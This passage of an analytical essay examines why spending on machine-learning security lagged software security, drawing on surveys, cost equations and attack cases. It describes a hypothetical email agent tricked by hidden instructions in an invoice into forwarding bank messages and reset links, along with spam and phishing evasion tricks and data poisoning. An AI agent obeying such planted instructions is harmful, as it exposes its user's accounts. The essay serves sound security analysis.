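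On these dates, models took about as long to get a security market as network software did, and somewhat longer than web applications. The earlier finishing date for models is generous, because only a handful of specialist startups existed in 2023, so their customers were hardly typical firms.

However, the starting events differ in kind. The Morris worm attacked thousands of working computers, while the 1998 and 2013 publications described techniques. Counting from a published technique would give software a much earlier start, because a 1972 study for the US Air Force had already described the buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Code Red used. The gap between that study and the late 1990s is more than 25 years, which makes network software look much slower than models.

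If we start instead with an attack on a product in public use, we could count models from 2016, when users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Models then took seven to ten years to get a security market, compared with ten to fourteen for network software. It is hard to defend counting models from the 2004 attacks on spam filters while still counting software from 1988, because the first date marks early research and the second a disaster. That choice would give models 19 to 22 years and make them look unusually slow.

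Spending on model security was far below spending on software security in the same year, by any count. Compared with software of the same age, though, it came at most slightly late, and it came no later than spending on network software security when both are timed from the same kind of event.

Web applications are the harder test of that second claim. Six years after SQL injection was first described, card companies were writing protection against it into contracts. By the same point after the 2013 results, Gartner was publishing advice on attacks against models, but no comparable contract required anyone to follow it.

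There is also reason to expect a market for securing models to have developed faster than the one for software. In 1988 there was no CVE list, no SDL and almost no security profession. Companies deploying models in the 2010s had security departments and budgets, and an industry of vendors was looking for new products to sell. All 28 organisations in Microsoft's 2020 interviews already knew the SDL. Given that head start, the market for securing models could be called slow even if it took only as long to develop as the one for software.

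The value of the head start depends on how much of it applies to AI models. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, note that the customs for reporting and repairing software flaws developed over 40 years. Those customs depend on vendors usually being able to issue a patch, but vendors often can't patch a model. Lohn and Hoffman expected users to take over more of the work from vendors, and thought it too early to say whether flaws in models would prove as damaging as flaws in software. A security department in 2015 could therefore have offered money and staff, but it would have had to reinvent much of its routine.

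The comparison also doesn't imply that ten years is a natural waiting period. Spending on software security rose after particular events, such as Code Red and the card companies' rules, and might have risen much later without them. Matching software's pace is also a low standard. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application. Now make sure it’s secure* argues that the software industry neglected security, still suffers the consequences, and should not repeat the mistake with machine learning. Spafford similarly complains that the multi-billion-dollar security industry still fails to protect far too many systems, partly because people ignored lessons available in 1988.

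## Were deployed models too new to attract security spending?

The simplest explanation for the lag is that companies had little to protect. Few firms ran models in the 2010s. Most of those models were used only inside the firm, where outsiders couldn't reach them, and staff read the outputs before acting on them, so an attacker had little to gain. If all of this is true, a manager who spent nothing on model-level security in 2016 made a sensible decision.

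Each step of this argument needs its own evidence, and the evidence is best for the claim that few firms ran models.

### How many firms used AI

*AI Adoption in America*, a working paper on the US Census Bureau's 2018 Annual Business Survey, reports that fewer than 6% of firms had used any of five AI-related technologies in the previous year: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers had 447,000 responses, so a small sample can't explain the low figure.

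The Bureau now tracks AI use through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and has included questions on AI since September 2023. The table compares the two surveys. The figures for 2023 and August 2025 come from the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), published by the AI developer Anthropic. The later figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, in which the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the Bureau's data.

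| Period | What the Bureau asked about | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Any of five AI-related technologies | Under 6% |
| Autumn 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Early August 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 9.7% |
| 3–16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 21 September–4 October 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October–1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

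Only rows based on the same survey question are comparable. Reported adoption nearly doubled between August and November 2025 because the Bureau had broadened its question to include firms that used AI only for marketing or paperwork. The effect was largest in manufacturing, where Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found the reported rate 159% higher on the new question than on the old.

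*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes another change in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first survey with the new name, the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

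On any of these wordings, most American firms were not using AI during the lag. But most American firms are tiny, and 57% have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce, by Allen's figures. They are also the most likely to have a security department. Most very large firms in the 2018 survey already reported some use of AI, and weighting the results by employment raises the overall rate from under 6% to just over 18%. A vendor of model security in 2018 would have been selling to those large firms, many of which had AI systems to protect, though for some that may have been only a self-driving warehouse vehicle.

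Large firms have stayed ahead since. Across the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, by Willison's calculation. AI use also varies widely by industry. In early May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

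Estimates weighted by employment are much less certain than the firm counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, another Census working paper, puts the employment-weighted share of firms using AI at 32% for the winter of 2025–26. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI in November 2025. Allen attributes much of the gap to differences in which firms the surveys reach, and suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to report using AI.

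All of these surveys count firms that use AI, including those that don't run a model. An accounting firm that pastes text into another company's chatbot counts as a user but has no model to defend. The adoption figures therefore overstate the number of possible customers for some kinds of model security, such as protection against copying.

A more direct test of the novelty argument is whether firms protect their models better as they gain experience. In the practitioner survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 5.7% of respondents worked at organisations that had kept models in production for more than five years. Organisations further along with AI had significantly more protective measures in place, while the number of employees made no detectable difference. This supports the argument, but the measures included general precautions such as documentation and incident response plans. The survey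 also can't show whether experience led firms to add protection or whether careful firms were more likely to get models into production.

### What the models did

There is less evidence that attackers could not reach the models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* summarises a 2020 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Across industries, companies most often used AI for service operations (which include field services, customer care and back-office work), product development, and marketing and sales. Carmakers used it most for manufacturing, and financial firms used it most for managing risk.

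Some of these uses fit the argument well. A model that predicts when a factory machine will need repair takes its inputs from the machine, and an engineer decides what to do. Customer care is different because customers supply the input. Much of a bank's risk work is different too, since loan applicants have an obvious reason to mislead the model. McKinsey's categories don't separate models that outsiders could influence from those they couldn't, so they don't show how many were exposed.

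A model that the public can't access directly may still process input from the public. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined machine-learning systems with millions of users at the organisation where they worked. They found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next model processed it. An attacker could therefore influence a model deep in the system by sending input to the first one.

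Evtimov and colleagues also found support for the novelty argument. Academic work often assumed that attackers could make tiny changes to the exact pixels a model received, but attackers had no such access to many of the systems they studied. To fool a camera, an attacker had to make a physical object or project an image in front of it, which takes more skill or equipment and might not be worth the effort.

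### One retailer, three models

Threat modelling, which Microsoft's SDL required for ordinary software, includes weighing an attacker's access against the likely reward. For a model, we can ask who can supply its input, what its output can do, and what the worst plausible loss is. A furniture retailer, for example, might run a sales forecast, a public chatbot and an agent with access to a mailbox.

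The forecast predicts how many of each chair the shops will sell next month. Its input is the retailer's own sales records, and a buyer in head office reads the prediction before placing an order. A rival who wanted to distort the forecast would have to buy chairs. If each chair costs $200 in the shop, creating false demand for 100 of them costs the rival $20,000. The retailer might then order 100 chairs too many, at perhaps $120 each, or $12,000 in total, and sell most of them later. The worst plausible loss is part of that $12,000, plus storage, so the attack costs the rival more than the retailer, and buying a product to prevent it would be a waste of money.

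The chatbot answers questions about delivery on the retailer's website. Anyone can type into it and keep trying, which matters because Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at first, even when they knew every detail of the system. But the chatbot only sends text back to the person who typed the question. A prankster could get it to insult the retailer's sofas and then post a screenshot, or a customer could demand a 90% discount that they had got it to promise. The likely result is bad publicity and a few disputed orders, and the retailer can switch the chatbot off. The loss would be much larger if its developers had connected it to customers' order histories without a check on who was asking.

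The agent reads the office manager's email, replies to routine messages and files invoices, all with the manager's authority. Anyone who knows the manager's address can give it input, even if the manager never opens the message. An attacker could send an invoice with hidden instructions to find messages about bank accounts and forward them, or request a password reset on another service and have the agent forward the reset link. The worst plausible loss therefore includes the contents of the mailbox and any account the manager can recover through it. An attempt takes only one email, which the attacker can also send to ten thousand other companies at almost no extra cost.

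These differences do not depend on the systems' age. They would remain even if the retailer launched all three systems on the same day and used the same language model for the chatbot and the agent. A forecasting system that has run for twenty years still gives a stranger little to attack. Permissions matter much more than age. If the agent could only draft replies and the manager had to send them, the worst possible loss would be much smaller, provided the manager read the drafts.

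The novelty argument is therefore more convincing when it is about exposure. Companies had little reason to buy protection for models like the forecast, however many they ran. Few had an agent like the one in the example before 2022, and the arrival of such agents gave them a reason to spend.

### Models that strangers attacked early

If security spending depends on exposure, companies should have protected the models that outsiders could reach and profit from deceiving, even in the early 2000s. Spam filters are a clear example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch those tricks, and spammers found new ones. Fraudsters likewise learned to avoid the behaviour that had given them away. Website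 owners manipulated links to climb the search rankings, and search engines changed their formulas in response.

Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game in which each side has costs. A spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes, *W*, that gets a message past the filter, and makes them only if

*W* < *U*(delivered) − *U*(blocked),

where *U* is what each outcome is worth to the spammer. The toy filter from the first section, which blocks any message scoring 3 or more, shows how this works. The spam message scored 4.5, so the spammer had to remove more than 1.5 points. Adding "invoice" and "regards" removed 1.7. Suppose each added word costs the spammer one unit, because a cluttered message sells less, and delivery is worth five units more than being blocked. Two words cost two units, so the spammer adds them. If the filter's owner retrains it so that each innocent word removes only 0.2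 points, the spammer needs eight words at a cost of eight units, and gives up.

The owner only has to make fooling the filter unprofitable. Nobody tries to fool the retailer's sales forecast because that would be unprofitable too.

In spam experiments by Dalvi and colleagues, a filter designed to anticipate the spammer's best move could greatly outperform an ordinary one. But the researchers assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew how the filter worked. Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, which Microsoft Research lists among its publications. They studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to get past it. Microsoft ran a large email service, so its own engineers faced this problem.

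According to Dalvi and colleagues, the only defence available in 2004 was to rebuild the classifier by hand each time attackers got around it, which took considerable labour. The people who maintained the model did much of this work, which continued for as long as the model was in use. Evtimov and colleagues' study is a later example of in-house effort, in which the company's own researchers examined its systems with full access to them.

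Malware detection differs in that the model is often the product. An antivirus company has to keep retraining its detector, because customers will leave if it stops catching new malware. The retraining can go wrong without any attack. One practitioner told Grosse and colleagues that a new model performed worse than the old one because a badly configured data filter had made a single family of malware too common in the training data.

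Firms rarely publish what they spend on keeping a filter or fraud model up to date. Given who did the work, the money probably came from budgets for running an email service, preventing fraud or developing a security product. Market estimates leave out this in-house work, including at the firms with the most exposed models, so part of the apparent lag comes from how spending is counted.

Rebuilding a filter helps when the owner can see that it has failed, for example because users complain about spam in their inboxes or cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. But no customer complains when a competitor copies a model by querying it or works out whose records were in the training data. A firm could be very good at keeping up with spammers and still have no protection against either attack.

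### Security companies that did not protect their models

The interview results that Siva Kumar and colleagues published in 2020 are harder to explain by novelty, because ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms. Only three of the 28 said they secured their machine-learning systems, and the three without a usable answer were all government bodies, so at least seven of the ten cybersecurity firms were not securing their models.

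These firms had security staff, and machine learning wasn't new to them. Some may have had good defences without thinking of them as such. An engineer who retrains a malware detector every week might describe that as improving the product and answer "no" when asked about securing it. But the organisations that answered "no" were also asking for guidance, which suggests they hadn't already solved the problem. A firm could have had some defences and still needed guidance if it had a routine for dealing with evasion but none for poisoning or theft, the two attacks the organisations feared most.

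Security companies had some awareness of the danger, at least by the time of Grosse and colleagues' survey. Its 15 respondents from IT security rated backdoors, evasion and membership inference as significantly more relevant than other respondents did. Yet the survey found no significant link between an organisation's field and how many protective measures it had. With so few security respondents, it could have missed a modest difference, but it would probably have detected a large one.

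## Did real attackers give companies a reason to pay?

A security company that left its own model unprotected may have judged that nobody was attacking it. Whether that judgement was fair depends on how often attackers targeted models. A survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues gives the best count of attacks for the years when model security lagged.

### Five attacks in 139 replies

Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether anyone or anything had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. The researchers then asked for short descriptions.

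| What the respondent described | Respondents | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another attack, such as a botnet or stolen computing power | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing usable | 9 | 6.5% |

Even five may be too high a count of real attacks. Two of the replies concerned image-recognition errors that sent autonomous vehicles along dangerous paths, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. A third described job seekers who used spam to improve their chances. The last two were cases of poisoning. One is vague, and the other describes a partner company's employees who were labelling training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

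Five may also be too few. Nine people gave no usable description. Another respondent, answering a later question, wrote that users had tested different comments to learn what set off the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results with each other. The five don't include this attempt at evasion. Up to 35 respondents were academics with no industry experience, and excluding them all would raise the share to 4.8% at most.

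Many respondents also worked at firms with little to attack. Fifty-six (40%) said their organisation was starting to develop models or still getting them into production. The paper gives inconsistent figures for organisations with models in production for one to four years. It reports 42 respondents, or 36.6%, but 42 of the 139 respondents is 30.2%, and 36.6% would be 51 people. The survey therefore can't give a reliable rate of attack per deployed model.

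Respondents' expectations matched what they had seen. About half (49.6%) rated the chance of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it high or very high. People who had encountered a circumvention, and people who expected an attack, worked at organisations with significantly more protective measures. This suggests that firms spend after an incident, but the influence may also run the other way, because a firm with an incident response plan, one of the measures counted, is more likely to notice an incident.

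### Why people thought they were safe

Grosse and colleagues also described each attack to respondents, without naming it, and asked why it was or wasn't relevant to them. The table gives the most common reasons for calling an attack irrelevant, with the number of replies for each.

| Attack | Most frequent reason | Next | Doubted that anyone would bother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Outsiders can't reach the training data (14) | Doesn't apply to our use (9) | 8 |
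| Evasion | Outsiders can't reach the inputs (11) | Doesn't apply to our use (10) | 7 |
| Membership inference | Doesn't apply to our use (10) | The data isn't sensitive (9) | 3 |
| Model stealing | Doesn't apply to our use (13) | Outsiders can't query the model (7) | 3 |

Most of these are sensible arguments about exposure. One firm trained its model on clinical studies it ran itself. Another used podcasts stored by several distributors, so an attacker would have had to corrupt the audio at more than one of them. Some firms replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Very few people claimed to have a defence against the attack itself, and one who did listed login controls, logging and encryption, which are ordinary IT security measures.

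Some of the reasoning was unsound. Five people dismissed evasion by citing the quality of their training data, although evasion happens after training. A practitioner who misunderstands an attack can't judge whether it is relevant, and only 28.7% of the sample claimed any knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

If practitioners were right that attackers had little access to their systems, that would explain much of their lack of concern. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* with a second survey, of 271 practitioners, between April and July 2023. Of these, 71.6% said outsiders had no access to their training data, and 48.1% said outsiders couldn't query the model either. Only 4.1% ran systems open to white-box evasion, in which the attacker can see inside the model as well as choose its inputs.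 But 34.6% ran systems open to evasion if the attacker didn't need to see inside the model, and 35.3% let outsiders both send queries and see the answers, the access needed to copy a model.

So roughly a third of these practitioners worked on a model that outsiders could attack directly. The true share may be higher, because a quarter of the sample skipped at least one question about access. Outsiders could also attack indirectly. At least 42% of respondents who kept their training data closed took some of it from public sources, where somebody could tamper with it first. Nearly half of all respondents adapted models that other organisations had built, which may contain backdoors. The survey's figures exclude insiders such as the resentful labellers.

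Grosse and colleagues found no correlation between how much respondents knew about AI security and how much access their systems allowed. Companies had apparently closed their models for other reasons, such as not wanting to sell access. A manager who felt safe because the company's models were closed was often right, but that protection would disappear once the company put a chatbot on its website.

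### Attackers who guess

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, argued that real attackers did target machine-learning systems, but with much simpler methods than those in research papers. They thought this was why practitioners had not made adversarial defences a priority.

A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. In the toy spam filter from the first section, the score is a sum of weights, so the gradient is the list of weights. A spammer who had that list would see that "regards" lowers the score by 0.9 points and "invoice" by 0.8, and would add "regards" first. A deep neural network may have thousands of inputs and a gradient that varies from one message to the next, but an attacker who can compute the gradient still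 knows exactly what to change. Attackers who can't compute it have to guess, though an experienced spammer can guess quite well.

Apruzzese and colleagues first looked for sophisticated attacks in the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then went through the logs of a commercial detector that uses image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to review. The researchers examined about 4,600 of these and stopped once they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

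The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred its logo (23), cropped images (20) or left out the name (16). Some pages used several tricks at once. Such methods had worked against text-recognition software for decades, and they still confused a modern detector. A product that hardened the classifiers against tiny, mathematically chosen pixel changes would have done little about a page with no logo.

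The researchers looked only at pages that left the detector uncertain. A really good adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the analysts would never have seen it. A finished page also doesn't show how its maker designed it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this second problem in their paper, and ended their conference talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering that they couldn't prove it yet. The claim that real attackers don't has lasted, but later support for it is weaker than it looks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

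Their account of Facebook's spam defences helps explain why attackers normally guess. A spammer has to pass four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that act unlike ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, with the kind of deep-learning classifier that researchers often attack. Someone who sends thousands of test posts to study that classifier will probably be blocked by the first layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time.

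Attackers clearly gave Facebook a reason to pay for security. *Facebook Immune System*, by the company's engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with full-time skilled staff, compromised accounts and global botnets. Like the owners of early spam filters, Facebook built its own defences, over several years.

A contest that security companies ran in 2021 suggests how much effort a skilled attacker needs. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by changing the pages' code but not their appearance. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. Their query counts ranged from 320 for the winners to 9,982 for the fourth-placed team, which had automated its attack. The third-placed contestant worked alone, made 608 queries and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors first, but that would have taken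 too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead.

The contest gives companies mixed evidence on whether to buy protection. Contestants could see the exact probability that each detector gave to each attempt, which real phishers usually can't. But one person beat seven detectors in under two weeks with no inside knowledge of them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) similarly notes that an attacker without gradients could change a malware file at random and keep whichever version fooled the detector best. If such an attack succeeds, the defender loses as much as it would to an attack that used gradients.

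Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that computing an adversarial example was cheap for criminals, but building a tool that could produce many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark was expensive. Since plenty of other attacks already got past detectors, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" Researchers had given managers little help with such decisions. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% never mentioned economics, and only three gave any cost in dollars.

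### When a stronger model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned the decision into an equation. A robust model is one that attackers can't easily fool, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, and that the robust model gets an attack wrong no more often than any other input. The two models then cost the same when

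*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*).

The left side of the equation adds the normal model's ordinary mistakes to the successful attacks on it. The right side does the same for the robust model, which makes more ordinary mistakes but is successfully attacked far less often. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to *z* = *Ap*. For a model that is 95% accurate and receives one attack per hundred inputs, *z* is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

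A successful attack often costs more than an ordinary mistake. An honest customer who gets a loan in error may pay it back, while a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. Suppose the robust model is 90% accurate and the standard model is 95% accurate. If one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model pays for itself when a successful attack costs 5.5 times as much as an ordinary mistake. If one in a thousand is, the attack has to cost more than 55 times as much. This calculation leaves out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can easily need 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. The result depends heavily on *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks, which almost no company had measured.

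Raff and colleagues then judged which attacks an average company should worry about. They thought evasion was realistic for attackers with limited knowledge of the model, but poisoning was not. They considered attacks that need complete knowledge of a system impractical, because anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. For example, somebody who can secretly alter a patient's scan could probably just edit the medical record. They also saw little point in stealing models. Researchers had copied a translation service for one pair of languages, but copying the whole product would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times.

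For the realistic attacks, Raff and colleagues recommended cheaper measures than a robust model. A company can ask for a credit card before granting access, retrain the model regularly so that old tricks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its predictions. They made exceptions for banks, governments and firms whose models go into other companies' products, such as Cylance's malware detector from the first section. Home users could install the detector, so researchers could take it apart and find text that made malicious files look safe. There, Raff and colleagues thought a more robust model was one of the few fixes available.

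Raff and colleagues' verdict on poisoning is the weakest part of their argument. Two of the five attacks in the survey by Grosse and colleagues were poisoning, and the sabotaged labels are a problem for the remedy Raff and colleagues prefer, which is to attach a digital signature to each labelled example. A signature proves that nobody has changed a label since it was entered, but a label that was wrong from the start would still have a valid signature. Raff and colleagues recognise that a hostile labeller could get round the scheme and suggest giving the same data to several labellers, but this would not help if most of them were sabotaging labels because they feared for their jobs.

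### Tay, a tax office and VirusTotal

Raff and colleagues took their real-world cases from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but left out attacks that people had carried out by hand. That excluded the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users had taught to post racist messages. If Apruzzese and colleagues are right that real attackers mostly work by hand, a list without such attacks will contain many researchers' demonstrations and few crimes.

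Only one of the eight remaining cases involved a thief who got away with money. Criminals in China stole photographs of other people and used deepfakes to make the faces move like a live person's. They got past the face recognition that a government tax office used to check identities, and collected $77 million through false invoices. The payments company Ant Group reported the case to MITRE. Raff and colleagues blamed the choice of face recognition, and would have preferred fingerprints or a cryptographic key that people had to collect in person. A buyer who followed that advice would have spent money on identity checks and nothing on securing the model.

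ATLAS also includes a poisoning case from 2020. Somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service security firms use to share suspicious files. Several antivirus vendors began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. The case shows that strangers could influence the data commercial detectors learn from. It is much less clear what the uploader gained or whether any customer was harmed.

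Microsoft's chatbot Tay publicly embarrassed the company, which could have prevented the incident by having someone review new data before Tay learned from it. None of the three incidents would have given a model-security startup an easy sales pitch.

These attacks, however, were the kind that people eventually notice, because they produced racist posts, missing tax money or useless files in a shared collection. A competitor who copies a model through ordinary queries leaves no evidence except the queries. A firm that doesn't monitor its model can't count such attacks, and few practitioners monitored theirs, as a later section describes. In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how easily they would detect an attack. They discarded the answers, which were spread too evenly around the middle of the scale, and warned that the real threat might be greater than practitioners'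 reports implied.

If firms notice only one attack in five, a survey in which 3.6% report an attack implies that 18% have had one. Nobody knows whether one in five is right. The real share is probably much higher for fraud, where the losses show up in the accounts, and lower for model stealing. The lack of reported evasion is therefore fairly good evidence that it was rare or caused only small losses, but we can learn almost nothing from the lack of reported theft.

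### Where 41% came from

Gartner (2022) announced that 41% of organisations had experienced a known AI privacy breach or security incident, and a manager who read the business press that year would have seen that figure. It was more than eleven times the share of practitioners who described an attack on a model to Grosse and colleagues.

Most of the difference comes from Gartner's question, which covered privacy breaches as well as security incidents, so an employee sending a file of training data to the wrong person could have counted. Among organisations with an incident, 60% reported that an internal party had compromised data. Excluding those leaves about 16% of all organisations. That is close to the 17.3% who reported any kind of circumvention to Grosse and colleagues, but the two questions differ too much for the match to mean much. Gartner's analyst concluded that companies worried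 too much about outsiders. Stopping insiders is mostly a matter of ordinary access control.

The samples differed too. According to AIwire (2022), Gartner questioned 699 people in the United States, Germany and Britain in late 2021, at organisations that had deployed AI or planned to. They answered for their whole organisations, whereas Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what they had encountered themselves. An executive at a large bank may know of an incident that most of its model builders have never heard of.

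In SC Media's *Three best practices for AI/ML security*, the chief revenue officer of HiddenLayer, a startup that sells AI security, cites a later Gartner report for the claim that one in four of these breaches was an adversarial attack. That would be about 10% of organisations, which is much closer to 3.6% but still nearly three times as high. The article also lists among Gartner's "leading findings" that 30% of AI cyberattacks in 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues quote what appears to be the same claim from 2020, when it was a prediction and not a count of attacks.

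Survey questions have since come closer to model-level security. Gartner (2025) reported that 32% of 302 security leaders had seen an attack through the prompt of an AI application in the previous 12 months, but companies setting budgets in 2018 didn't have that figure.

### What an attack would have to cost

Suppose a product that protects a model costs $50,000 a year. If the chance of an attack in any year is *q*, and the product stops a share *s* of attacks, then it pays for itself when the loss from one attack is at least

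50,000 ÷ (*q* × *s*).

The 3.6% figure is the share of respondents who had ever encountered an attack on a model and described it, over however many years they had worked with AI. Using it for *q* gives a loss of $1.4 million, but *q* is an annual rate, and the 3.6% also counts people rather than firms or models. If respondents had worked with AI for four years on average, which is generous given that few of their employers had run models for more than five, the annual rate falls to 0.9%. The table shows how much the result depends on assumptions like this one.

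| Assumptions | Annual chance of attack | Share stopped | Loss at which the product pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% wrongly treated as annual | 3.6% | 100% | $1.4 million |
| 3.6% spread over four years | 0.9% | 100% | $5.6 million |
| The same, with a weaker product | 0.9% | 50% | $11.1 million |
| The same, if firms notice one attack in five | 4.5% | 50% | $2.2 million |
| A system that somebody attacks every year | 100% | 50% | $100,000 |

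The furniture retailer's sales forecast, where the worst plausible loss was under $12,000, doesn't come near any of these thresholds, and the retailer's chatbot probably doesn't either. The tax office does, because it had $77 million at stake. A product that always worked would have been worth $50,000 a year to the office even if the chance of an attack was only one in 1,500. But a different identity check would have been cheaper, and a sensible buyer compares a product with the best alternative as well as with doing nothing.

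Given what managers knew between 2013 and 2021, most firms were therefore right not to buy AI security products. Few outsiders could reach their models, publicised incidents were rare and mostly cheap to fix, and the products would have had to prevent losses in the millions to be worth buying. But the firms in the last row of the table, such as banks, security vendors and large websites, faced attackers all the time and had good reason to spend, even if the money went to their own engineers.

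Few firms checked whether anyone was attacking their models, and that is harder to excuse. A manager in 2018 did not have the survey by Grosse and colleagues, and usually assumed there were no attacks because nobody had complained. A firm could have made its own estimate of *q* by logging queries and having someone check a few hundred predictions a year, which would have cost far less than $50,000.

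## Why is it hard to say when a model is behaving incorrectly?

Someone checking a model's predictions needs to know which ones are wrong. This is easy when a model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. But people may not agree on whether a loan should have been refused, or how generously a chatbot should have answered a complaint. The checker then can't tell whether the output is the result of an attack, a mistake, or a judgement that the firm merely dislikes.

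### A vulnerability needs a rule

In software security, a flaw counts as a vulnerability because it lets somebody break a rule. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition in a guide by the CERT team, which defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The report summarises a July 2022 workshop where people from industry, universities, law and government discussed whether flaws in AI fit the usual procedures of software security.

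A security rule doesn't have to be written down. Everybody, including Microsoft, agreed that strangers shouldn't be able to run programs on its customers' web servers. A researcher could prove that the Code Red flaw broke this rule by running a harmless program through it.

Most inputs to a learned model have no rule that defines the correct output. A model that reads handwritten digits, for instance, typically learns from 60,000 small pictures, each labeled with the correct digit. About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different pictures are possible in that format (784 pixels, each with 256 shades). For nearly all of them, nobody has decided what the model should answer, and most have no sensible answer because they look like static.

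Musser and colleagues report deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. They give the example of a person whose sunglasses make it harder for a face-recognition system to recognise them, and who may be wearing them to evade the police or just to block the sun. Evtimov and colleagues point out that companies face the same uncertainty while a system is running. When a model gets an input unlike anything in its training data, its owner can't easily tell whether it reflects something new in the world or comes from an attacker.

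### The definition that researchers use

Researchers still needed something to measure. In principle, an adversarial example is any input *x*′ that an attacker has made and that the model gets wrong. If *O*(*x*′) is the correct answer, this means *f*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*′). Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that this version is hard to use because it requires someone who knows *O*, the correct answer for every possible input. The usual definition starts instead from an input *x* that the model already classifies correctly. An adversarial example is then any *x*′ such that

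*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) and ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the size of the change, such as the number of pixels that differ, and *ε* is a small limit that the researcher chooses. The definition assumes that a change within *ε* can't alter the correct answer, so the known answer for *x* also applies to *x*′. A researcher can then score a model by the share of test inputs on which no change within *ε* fools it, without asking anyone to judge a new picture. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found much the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

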